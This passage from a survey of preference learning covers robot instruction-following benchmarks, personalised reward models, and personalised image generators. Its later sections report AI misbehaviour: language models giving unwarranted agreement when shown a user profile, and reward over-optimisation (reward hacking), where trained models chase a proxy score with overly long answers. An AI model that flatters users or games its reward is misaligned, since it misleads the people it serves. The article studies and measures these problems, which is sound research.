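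| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 20.7 | 76.9 | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| π0-fast | 86.9 | 80.0 | 27.6 | 73.1 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.0 | 10.2 | 71.8 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

π0.5 may never have properly followed users' motion and skill preferences, even though it had high success rates on those tasks. Its satisfaction scores are almost exactly a quarter of its success rates, which is what a robot would get if every completed attempt earned the lowest mark above zero. So a satisfaction score of 24.4% probably does not mean that π0.5 did as the user wished a quarter of the time.

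The problem is easier to see with user profiles, because a robot that takes the wrong object usually fails the task as well. With these profiles, π0.5's success rate fell to 19.1%, the same as its satisfaction score.

### What fine-tuning taught, and where it stopped working

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations that followed the stated preferences.

| Test of the fine-tuned model | Success | Satisfaction | Average mark in completed attempts |
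|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks and layouts | 85.0% | 82.5% | 0.97 |
| Same tasks and preferences, unseen layouts | 37.5% | 28.4% | 0.76 |

The robot can clearly learn to follow such instructions. (The paper's overall satisfaction score for the untrained model, 37.9%, is a doubtful baseline because it is higher than the scores for all three kinds of preference.) Satisfaction fell by 54 percentage points when the furniture and objects were in new places, mostly because the robot failed to complete tasks. When it completed a task, it still followed the preference fairly well.

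Adding demonstrations in new layouts helped more than adding demonstrations in the same layouts. Adding demonstrations of the same task without a preference also helped more, perhaps because comparing the two kinds shows which part of the movement comes from the preference.

Training on preferences can also make a robot worse at tasks where nobody states a preference. A model that learned ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards completed only 52.3% of such tasks. A model trained on both kinds of data together completed 91.0%. However, it completed only 66.9% of tasks with motion preferences, compared with 90.0% after training on preferences alone.

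Mixed training also worked better when the user only hinted at the preference. For example, they might mention that the mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, instead of asking for the handle. Satisfaction on such prompts was 70.1% after mixed training and 42.6% after training on preferences alone.

### Two preferences at once

People rarely have just one preference, and a developer cannot demonstrate every combination. In LIBERO-PeRM's combination test, the robot learns two preferences from separate demonstrations and then has to follow both in one attempt. For example, it might have to move slowly and grip by the handle. Success and satisfaction were both 25.0%, compared with 58.3% in the conditions the robot had trained on.

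Isolating a preference is the reverse problem. The training data show preferences A and B together, and also A alone, so B can be inferred from the difference. The test then requires B without A. The robot completed the task in 37.5% of attempts, but its satisfaction score was 0%, so no completed attempt earned even a quarter mark. It had apparently learned A and B as a single way of moving and could not separate them.

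Preferences can also contradict each other, as "speed up" and "slow down" do. Scoring is lenient in these cases, because the robot only has to complete the task and satisfy either preference, and the software counts the higher of the two scores. Even so, success was only 66.0% and satisfaction 47.8%, down from 73.0% and 63.4% without the conflict. The robot did not consistently favor either preference.

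In the last test, the preference is incompatible with the task. The benchmark treats completing the task as correct, but the robot completed it and violated the preference in only 33.3% of trials. In 29.2% it followed the preference and failed the task, and in 37.5% it did neither. These percentages match 8, 7 and 9 trials out of 24, so the difference between the first two may be due to chance. The trials where it did neither matter more, because a user who gives contradictory instructions would still expect the robot to follow one of them. A person could ask which instruction mattered, but the benchmark does not test whether a robot can tell when to ask.

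LIBERO-PeRM has other limits. It runs entirely in simulation, and Li and colleagues chose the preferences in advance instead of collecting them from users. They kept only preferences that people can express in words and software can check, which excludes carrying coffee in a way that *looks* careful. Fifteen people rated how plausible the chosen preferences would be in a home, giving them 8.35 out of 10 on average, but they did not live or work with a robot.

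### Completing the task without listening

A robot can often complete a task without understanding the instruction. If there is one carrot and one plate on the table, a policy can guess what to do from the camera images. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested instruction-following more directly in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*. They collected failed attempts by five VLAs in simulation and had a vision-language model write a correction for each, such as where to move the gripper. They then repeated each attempt with the correction, with a version that reversed its advice, or with no correction but new random noise.

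| Repeated attempt | Success, three general VLAs | Success, two VLAs designed to follow instructions better |
|---|---|---|
| New noise, no correction | 28.2% | 11.2% |
| Correction | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Reversed correction | 11.8% | 3.4% |

Trying again without a correction worked best. That comparison is slightly biased against corrections, since the corrected attempts reused the noise that had led to the failure. The comparison with reversed corrections does not have this problem, and the real corrections were not significantly better than the reversed ones for any of the five models.

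Park and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause. A typical recording has one instruction for the whole attempt, so a policy can learn to use language only to identify the task. They therefore added a sentence describing each segment of movement, such as moving left or closing the gripper, and retrained the same models. In about 84% of cases, the arm then moved further in the stated direction when given a correction than when given its opposite. This was up from 53%, where chance is 50%, but success rates hardly changed.

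Even these models had not learned to follow instructions in general. In one new task, a transparent barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the models could tell which side was open only from the instruction. Every successful attempt went over the barrier. When the instruction named the end of the carrot to grasp, the models chose the correct end no more often than chance. The added sentences had mostly described directions and rarely mentioned parts of objects. This second failure is more relevant to ordinary tasks, because choosing an end of a carrot is much like choosing the handle of a mug, while obstacles completely invisible to the cameras are unusual.

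Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, found that instructions with similar meanings can produce very different movements, and that no wording may work if the robot lacks the skill. This is a robot's version of the steerability gap. They trained a language model to reword the instruction as the robot works, by trying 16 variants of each sequence of instructions on the robot and keeping the one that raised success most. A second network predicts whether rewording will help, and the robot gets the user's original words if the prediction is too low. The system makes the robot succeed more often, but it doesn't learn how the user would like the task done.

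### Correcting a robot while it works

An instruction given at the start cannot cover everything that might happen, so researchers have also built robots that people can correct aloud. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between two policies. Every four seconds, a high-level policy takes in the camera images and outputs a short command, such as "pick up the bag". A low-level policy turns the command into movements of two arms.

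To intervene, the user says "stop" and then something like "move a bit to the left". The software passes this correction to the low-level policy in place of the high-level policy's command, and the arm moves. It also saves the correction with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the user spoke. Later, the developers fine-tune only the high-level policy on the saved corrections, so that it learns to give them itself.

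The robot's tasks were to pack three objects into a small bag, prepare trail mix and clean a plate, with 20 trials for each method and task. Success rates varied by stage. Before any corrections, the robot packed one object in 65% of trials but never packed all three.

| Task | Gain with live corrections | Gain after fine-tuning, with nobody speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 25 to 50 points | 20 to 45 points |
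| Preparing trail mix | 30 to 45 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Cleaning a plate | 15 to 25 points | 15 to 25 points |

The ranges cover the different stages of each task. Much of the benefit remained after the person stopped talking. The people giving corrections had no background in robotics, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary users. But the low-level policy can only carry out the kinds of commands it was trained on, and the robot often failed even with live corrections. Most of the corrections addressed mistakes rather than preferences, though asking for more M&M's in the trail mix is closer to a preference.

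Some remarks do not name a movement. When a robot clearing a table picks up a bowl and the user objects "that's not trash", the robot has to infer that it should put the bowl back. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a vision-language model as the high-level policy. The model takes in the remark and the current images and writes the next short command. It does this once a second, and immediately whenever the user speaks.

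Few recordings contain such remarks, so the researchers generated them. They cut demonstrations into skills lasting one to three seconds, such as picking up lettuce. For each skill, another model wrote something a user might have said just before, for instance a request to add lettuce to a sandwich. The high-level policy then learned to predict the skill from the remark and the images.

An evaluator who did not know which system was running judged whether each command suited the request and the scene. Hi Robot's commands were over 40% more accurate than GPT-4o's in the same role. A single VLA without the high-level policy did not react to remarks made during the task. When trained without the invented remarks, Hi Robot ignored clarifications and used ingredients the user had ruled out. The robot carried out the short commands almost perfectly when an expert typed them, so the difficulty in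 these tasks was mostly in interpreting the user, whereas in *Yell At Your Robot* it was mostly in the movements.

Ai and colleagues develop the same idea by coaching π0.7. On five tasks that they had not deliberately included in the robot's data, a high-level policy trained on coaching sessions did about as well as a live human coach. Nobody had to demonstrate the movements by remote control. π0.7's training data also showed it putting dishes in one bin and rubbish in another, but it was much better than earlier models at doing the opposite on request. This is good evidence that it follows instructions, since a robot that ignored them would use the wrong bins. However, the test covered only where objects go, so it doesn't show whether π0.7 follows instructions about how to move its arm.

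Corrections can also come too late. In *RoboThink* (2026), a robot began the wrong task and received the right instruction after three chunks of movement. It then completed the right task in only 7% of episodes. When it first retraced its movements, it succeeded in 91%, because it was back in a position from which it had learned to do that task.

### Adding the correction to the movement

If a policy does not respond to words, software can apply the correction to its motor commands instead. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, have a person watch a failed attempt and write a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model extracts a direction, a rough size and a time window. During the next attempt, the software adds a push to the policy's own command aₜ:

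$$a_t' = a_t + w\,\phi(t)$$

The number w gives the direction and size of the push, and φ(t) rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 within the time window. "More" becomes a push of between 0.5 and 0.8 of the largest step the controller allows. If the policy moves the gripper down by 0.1 of that step and w adds 0.6, the gripper moves down by 0.7 of the step when φ(t) is 1. After two seconds, the policy alone controls the gripper again.

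On a real arm whose base the researchers had moved, such sentences raised the number of successful pick-and-place trials from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two tests with familiar objects, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. They did not help with folding a shirt or stacking boxes, which need a better plan rather than a longer reach. In simulation, the robots had the right target but made a movement of the wrong size on only 22% to 23% of the instructions they failed. On about half, they misunderstood the instruction, for example by taking "the middle bowl" to mean the one in the middle of the camera image.

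The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so it is unclear how well other people would judge their size and timing. A fixed push can also make the robot fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. On one microwave task, it rescued 5 of 9 failed attempts but ruined 8 of 41 successful ones. Because the policy's weights never change, somebody has to write a new sentence for each new task or change in the robot's surroundings.

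## Learning what one person wants

Someone who always wants the same thing shouldn't have to ask for it every time. A reader who wanted a two-sentence answer about bread probably wants a two-sentence answer about yeast as well. Preference training could teach a model what that reader wants, but it usually mixes their choices with everyone else's.

### What a pooled score does to a minority

Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer essays. Fitting a single Bradley-Terry score to all their choices puts short answers ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 above essays. If a model that gives both styles equally often is then trained on this score with a KL penalty of strength β = 1, it gives short answers 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, which allows stronger optimisation, it gives them 98% of the time, so the users who prefer essays rarely get one.

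Weaker optimisation does not solve this, because the model still has no information about who is asking. At β = 1, the style suits the reader 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Giving everybody short answers raises this to 60%, the highest rate possible without information about the reader. With perfect information about each reader, a model could reach 100%.

Whether 60% is good enough depends on why people disagree. If 40% of raters chose a poster with a six-fingered pianist because they overlooked the hand, pooling the ratings corrects their mistake. Pooling is also a reasonable way to choose a default that people can change by typing "be brief". It works badly for lasting tastes that are hard to put into words, and worse when the same people are repeatedly in the minority. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out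 that one user may be in the minority on all of formality, detail and communication style. If users split 60/40 on each of the three independently, only 22% like all three defaults, and 6% dislike all three.

Developers can't detect a split in taste from pooled choices. Short answers would win 60% of comparisons if 60% of people always chose them, but also if everybody chose them 60% of the time. Developers therefore have to record who made each choice.

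Pooling can even overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But a single score fitted to all the comparisons puts red first, because red wins seven of its ten comparisons and blue wins only six. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), RLHF does follow majorities if developers have only one person label each comparison.

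### Four ways to represent a user

| Representation | What the developer stores | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Written profile | A description that goes into the prompt | The model may misapply it |
| Learned vector | A list of numbers that the model takes as an extra input | The user can't read or edit it |
| Mixture of types | A weight for each of several shared reward models | It can't express a taste outside those types |
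| Separate weights | A small set of added network weights for each user | It takes more storage and training |

A written profile is the easiest to set up, but language models don't always make good use of it. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), the small language model Qwen3-4B read a description of the user and compared candidate texts in pairs. Its choices were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. When it picked one of 30 candidates, the result was 1.3% better than a random pick, compared with 15.5% better for a reward model trained for individual users. The test defined the right choice by word overlap with a reference text, which is a crude measure of taste.

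A profile can also influence answers to unrelated questions. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user whose profile mentions a love of lively gatherings at home. When the user asked about buying something for a moody cat, words such as "reunion" and "lively" became far more likely in the answer.

The mixture approach assumes that people care about the same few things to different degrees. *LoRe* (2025) learns several reward functions r₁ to r_K that all users share, and gives each user u a set of weights:

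$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, r_k(x, y)$$

Suppose one function rewards brevity and the other rewards technical detail. A two-sentence answer about bread scores 3 for brevity and 0 for detail, while an essay on starch scores 0 and 2. For a reader who gives brevity a weight of 0.8 and detail a weight of 0.2, the short answer totals 2.4 and the essay 0.4, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that this reader chooses the short answer 88% of the time. With the weights reversed, the totals are 0.6 and 1.6, and the prediction falls to 27%.

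To add a new user, the software keeps the shared functions fixed and looks for the weights that best explain that person's choices:

$$w_u = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)} -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \big[r_k(x, y_+) - r_k(x, y_-)\big]\Big)$$

This requires far less data than training a reward model from scratch, because it estimates a handful of numbers instead of millions. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a similar design and fits a new user's preferences from a few dozen ranked pairs. PASTA also sorts users into types, but it starts over in each session.

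Even a few dozen pairs may be more than most people supply. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses PRISM, one of the few public datasets that link choices to individuals. Dropping users with fewer than six conversations left 1,287 people, with an average of six each. A second dataset has about 3,750 labelled pairs per person, but covers only 40 people.

If a system can't work out a user's type, developers can at least avoid neglecting any type. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) groups raters by their choices, then trains one chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. This protects the minority better than a single reward model does, but everybody still gets the same chatbot.

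### Image generators with a user as input

People struggle to describe their visual taste, so it is an obvious candidate for a learned vector. In *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) condition one image model on four examples per user, each with a caption, a picture the user preferred and one they rejected. A vision-language model processes the four examples, and its internal numbers become the user's vector u. New layers in the image generator Stable Cascade let this vector affect the picture alongside the caption.

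The training loss is the same as in Diffusion-DPO, except that the model being trained also receives u, so its error on a picture y also depends on the user.

When two people disagree about the same pair of posters, their choices no longer cancel out, because the model can learn to remove noise better from the first poster when given one person's vector and better from the second when given the other's. Only the new layers change during training. The software sometimes replaces u with zeros so that the model also works for people who have given no examples.

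Dang and colleagues first tried this with three simulated users, each of whom always chose the picture with the higher score on one automatic measure.

| Model | Fit to the caption (CLIP) | Beauty (Aesthetic) | Predicted preference (HPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Cascade | 31.97 | 5.33 | 23.87 |
| Diffusion-DPO without user information | 32.48 | 5.46 | 25.96 |
| One model with the user as input | 32.66 | 5.92 | 27.51 |
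| A separate model for each user | 32.96 | 6.42 | 28.61 |

The shared model achieved 54% to 77% of the separate models' gains. Diffusion-DPO without user information achieved 12% to 52%, but it learned from the original human labels rather than the simulated users' choices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

The test on real users used Pick-a-Pic, whose picture pairs come from about 5,000 people. GPT-4o saw four of a user's past choices and judged which of two new pictures that user would prefer. When the user's actual choice was known, GPT-4o matched it 83% of the time. It favoured the personalised model's pictures over the original model's 83% of the time for users in the training data and 78% for new ones (the paper's abstract gives 76%).

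These figures overstate the benefit of personalisation. The original Stable Cascade had no preference training, so some of the wins must come from qualities that nearly everyone likes. A comparison with pooled Diffusion-DPO on the same real users would have separated the two effects. Dang and colleagues also found that a classifier given a user's vector placed the right person among its top 16 guesses out of 300 in 90% of cases. But the examples include captions, so the classifier may have recognised what people ask for rather than what they like.

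In *Premier*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) build a new user's vector from earlier users' vectors. They first trained a vector for each of 1,000 people, using 40 to 80 pictures that person liked, along with an added network that combines the vector with every word of the prompt. At first, the network learned a generic taste and made little use of the vectors, so they added a loss term that pushes different users' results apart.

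A new user has too few pictures to train a vector of 30,720 numbers reliably. Premier instead keeps the 1,000 existing vectors eᵢ fixed and learns only how much of each to use:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i\, e_i$$

Wang and colleagues used eight pictures from each of 50 new users to compare this method with the original image model, FLUX.1-dev, and with a separate set of added weights (a LoRA) for each user. A scoring model, given examples of what each user liked and disliked, rated the results. Pictures the users had liked scored 0.889.

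| | FLUX.1-dev | Premier | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the user's taste | 0.395 | 0.689 | 0.710 |
| Fit to the caption (CLIP) | 0.309 | 0.318 | 0.301 |
| Storage per user | None | 61 KB | 10.7 MB |
| Training time per user | None | 30 minutes | 1.2 hours |

Separate weights for each user matched taste slightly better but made the model worse at following captions. In one case, the user asked for three airplanes and got two. Premier's added network takes 1.8 GB, so the method saves storage only with more than about 170 users.

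Borrowing from earlier users helped most when a person's history had fewer than eight pictures. With a longer history, directly training a new vector gave better scores. The variety of earlier users also mattered. In a smaller test, cutting their number from 1,000 to 100 lowered the taste score from 0.70 to 0.50. Someone whose taste resembles nobody else's would probably gain little from borrowing.

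Premier learns only from pictures that people liked, which makes it easier to use than methods that need rejected pictures too. But if someone has saved ten watercolours of cats, those pictures don't show whether the person likes watercolours or cats. Forty experts preferred Premier's results to those of competing methods, but they were judging on behalf of users, after looking at six pictures that each user had liked.

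### Whether a few preferences explain most choices

The mixture approach works only if a small set of preferences covers most of what people care about. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) looked for such a set in 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4o suggested possible reasons for each choice, producing 4,469 different phrases. The researchers grouped these into 230 categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. Clarity appeared in 48%, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

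The 21 categories cover more than 89% of the phrases, but this figure doesn't measure how well they predict people's choices. Predicting a choice also requires knowing how much weight a given person puts on each possible reason. For example, someone who values both thoroughness and conciseness still has to choose between the essay and the two sentences.

Fifty people then looked at some of the comparisons and selected possible reasons for the original rater's choice. They chose GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time. They were explaining strangers' decisions, so they may have found an explanation plausible even if it wasn't the real one. The most common categories are also mostly standards that people share, since hardly anyone wants an unclear or inaccurate answer. The study supports the idea of a common vocabulary of reasons, but doesn't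 show how many numbers it takes to describe the differences between people.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular person. It uses 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of what that user needed from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to every question, one that met those needs and one that deliberately left them unmet. Human annotators rated both above 4 out of 5 on average for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the user's own criteria, the answers that met the needs averaged about 4.9 and the others about 1.5.

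The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the suitable answer in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. It may have had an advantage because it had also written the answers. Five models fine-tuned on individual users' choices scored only 49% to 68%, though the researchers had to adapt them because the benchmark has one question per user.

The models got these scores without any information about the user. When Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably needed now. So the history contained useful information that ordinary reward models couldn't extract.

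A language model wrote the answers to specification, so the benchmark tests whether a reward model can recognise a stated need, not whether it can predict someone's choice. Results are less encouraging when people judge answers meant for them. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict if users of a research assistant would like parts of its output. None did significantly better than always predicting the most common response.

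### Corrections as evidence about a person

People reveal preferences without filling in comparisons, for instance when they tell a coding agent to delete its temporary files before finishing. An agent could remember that remark, but remembering it is not enough. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, showed this with two months of one person's conversations with coding agents, which contained 142 cases where the agent had acted against a correction. They turned 19 of them into new tasks with 29 checks, and removed the preference from each request. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help:

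| How the agent received past preferences | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| All rules as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit checks | 70.1% |

Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. In response, Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce, which turns each correction into a rule and, where possible, a test of whether the agent followed it.

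The first step is to decide whether a correction should last. As with the mug handle, the same words can express a permanent taste or a need that applies only today. TellOnce discards instructions meant for one task and records whether the others apply everywhere or only to one project. It then compares each new rule with existing ones, so a later correction can replace an earlier one.

Next, a language model writes a check. For simple rules this can be a short program, and for others it is a set of criteria for another model to apply. TellOnce tests the check on invented examples of obeying and breaking the rule, and uses it only if it classifies them all correctly. TellOnce never changes the agent's weights, but during later tasks a failed check can block an action or send the answer back for revision.

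In the main experiments, three simulated users corrected the agent during a first set of tasks and stayed silent during a second. On ClawArena, a test of work in changing environments, GPT-5.6 Sol violated a preference in 39.2% of rounds with TellOnce, compared with 81.5% with the best competing system and 100% without memory. On travel planning, the figures were 12.6%, 15.6% and 56.2%. Task scores stayed about the same.

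GPT-5.6 Sol violated a preference in 55.5% of ClawArena rounds when it had the same rules as plain text but no checks. So well-written rules seem to account for more of the improvement on that test than the checks do. The remaining violation rate of 39.2% is still high for a system meant to spare people from repeating themselves, and real users may give vaguer corrections than simulated ones.

Feedback can also improve an answer in a way that automatic evaluation misses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 500 difficult requests with good answers and had a model insert four kinds of errors into the answers. In one answer, the model changed a command that deleted inactive accounts so that it deleted all accounts. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers with or without a simulated user's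 feedback. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged which revision was better. The last column covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other didn't, so the judge should always have picked the revision with feedback.

| Revising model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
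|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real feedback | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real feedback | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble recognising a correction it couldn't have made itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix alone and 72.2% on errors it could fix only with feedback.

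The results for real conversations are less certain because another model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge could also declare a tie, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The researchers removed feedback that applied to only one person, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. If judges often miss corrections that matter to everyone, they are unlikely to be better at noticing corrections that matter to one person.

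### Flattery and narrowing

Fitting a model to an individual may cause problems even when it works. A model that gives people what they like may tell them what they want to hear and show them less and less of anything else.

There is fairly strong evidence that language models flatter users more when given a profile of them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited agreement, many of them containing claims that deserved a correction. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase came from the profile matching the user, not from the extra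 text. But the users were invented and the messages were designed to elicit agreement, so everyday rates may be quite different.

A chatbot with a memory can also flatter users by confirming that they once told it something they never said. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this behavior.

Narrowing is harder to measure because it would appear in the range of views and styles that someone sees over months. The closest evidence comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), which found that models mirrored users' perspectives more when the conversation revealed more about them. An image generator could create a similar loop. If it shows someone only soft colours, they can't choose bold ones, and their later choices will seem to confirm the original estimate of their taste.

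A chatbot can personalise its answers without agreeing with the user. For example, it can learn that a user likes two-sentence answers and still correct that user's mistakes in two sentences. For political discussions, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* recommends recognising the user's views while also introducing others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the user's profile when a task calls for factual correction. A reward model could also separate personalisation from agreement. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) splits the preferences users share from those that divide them, so a developer could in principle personalise only the second part.

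This separation is difficult when people ask for personal advice, since there may be no fact to check. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* that models flatter in such cases partly because they consider only the person asking. Their method also considers the other people affected. In one example, a researcher who is too busy to review conference papers wants to let an AI write the reviews. The model being trained names the papers' authors, the conference official in charge and the researcher's partner as others with a stake in the decision.

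The model then writes ten possible replies, and a frozen copy of it simulates whether each person, including the user, would accept or veto each one. A reply that everybody accepts becomes the preferred half of a preference pair, and one that anybody vetoes becomes the rejected half, with no human labeling. Unlike averaging, vetoes prevent a majority from outvoting one person who would be harmed. Training uses the DPO loss with an added term that keeps the preferred reply likely.

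Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four families of language models. Ideally, every figure in this table would be zero:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General advice: gap between the model's and people's rates of endorsing the user's action | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| User states an intention to cause harm: model endorses it | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Online readers blamed the user for a conflict: model takes the user's side | 75.0% | 34.1% |
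| Each side describes the same conflict: model tells both they did nothing wrong | 62.9% | 26.6% |

Training a model to stay neutral was not a good substitute. When users announced something harmful, the neutral model almost never took an explicit position and often reassured them about their feelings instead.

The new method can make a model too critical. In one test, the model more often blamed users whom Reddit readers had considered innocent, though those readers' verdicts are a debatable standard. The simulated people may also reflect the model's own stereotypes.

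A model can learn a user's taste while still considering other people, since nobody else is affected by whether an answer about bread is two sentences long. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test models fitted to individual users, so it is unclear whether the improvement would remain when the prompt includes a profile of the user.

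## What happens when a model is trained too hard on a score

Flattery is one symptom of *over-optimisation*, also called reward hacking, which means training or selecting so hard for a score that it keeps rising while people's real satisfaction falls. This can happen even when a reward model ranks ordinary outputs well, because training searches for the outputs with the highest scores. These tend to be unusual, and the preference pairs contain few outputs like them. Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once someone makes it a target.

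### How a good score goes wrong

Random errors in a score make training disappointing but not harmful. Suppose a poster's score r is its utility U plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves. Among posters with a given score, the average utility is then

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid r] = \bar{U} + (r - \bar{r})\,\frac{\text{Var}(U)}{\text{Var}(U) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

where the bars mark averages over all posters. If the two variances are equal, a poster that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, and the other 2 points are luck. Selecting for higher scores still improves the posters, though by less than the scores suggest. This argument comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They infer that when quality actually falls, either the errors are less well behaved than this or something else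 has gone wrong.

The more likely cause is that the reward model learns a rule that holds only for ordinary outputs. Suppose the answers about bread in the preference data have between 20 and 200 words, and the longer ones are usually more informative. The reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true in that range. Training then pushes the chatbot towards 1,000-word answers, where the rule is false but no preference pair contradicts it. Gao and colleagues saw trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

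### The curve of gains and losses

Measuring over-optimisation requires many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to get from people, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers for a smaller model's score and tracked how the gold model's score changed.

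With best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original model depends only on the number of candidates: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Let d be its square root. The gold score, counted from the original model's average, followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements, and this β has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty. The slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). Past d = α/β, the selected answers are worse than answers picked at random. With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives these values:

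| Candidates n | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers works about as well as choosing from 4. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the curve was R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model to achieve the same gain, so the same KL divergence reflects different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the decline. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger chatbot gained less from the training, but its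 gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model.

These results come from GPT-3 models, and no people took part. The gold model and the smaller models trained to imitate it may also share weaknesses, in which case the results would understate the damage.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, although they train no separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the curve from earlier reinforcement learning work fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

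The other extension concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true utility in a simplified setting:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that training allows, σ the spread of utility among outputs, and p the share of outputs that suit a given request. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, so at most they can identify the best of those that suit the request. The best of N draws from a bell curve improves only like √(2 log N), so the benefit of extra data grows very slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data's limit by 38%. The formula also suggests that K should grow with log M, because raising K beyond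 that adds nothing to the possible gain and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed √(log M) closely, but for the smallest reward model, log M without the root fitted almost equally well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. They have not yet tested the formula with human labels, or by training a policy instead of selecting and reweighting its answers.

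### Oversaturated colours and bent tennis rackets

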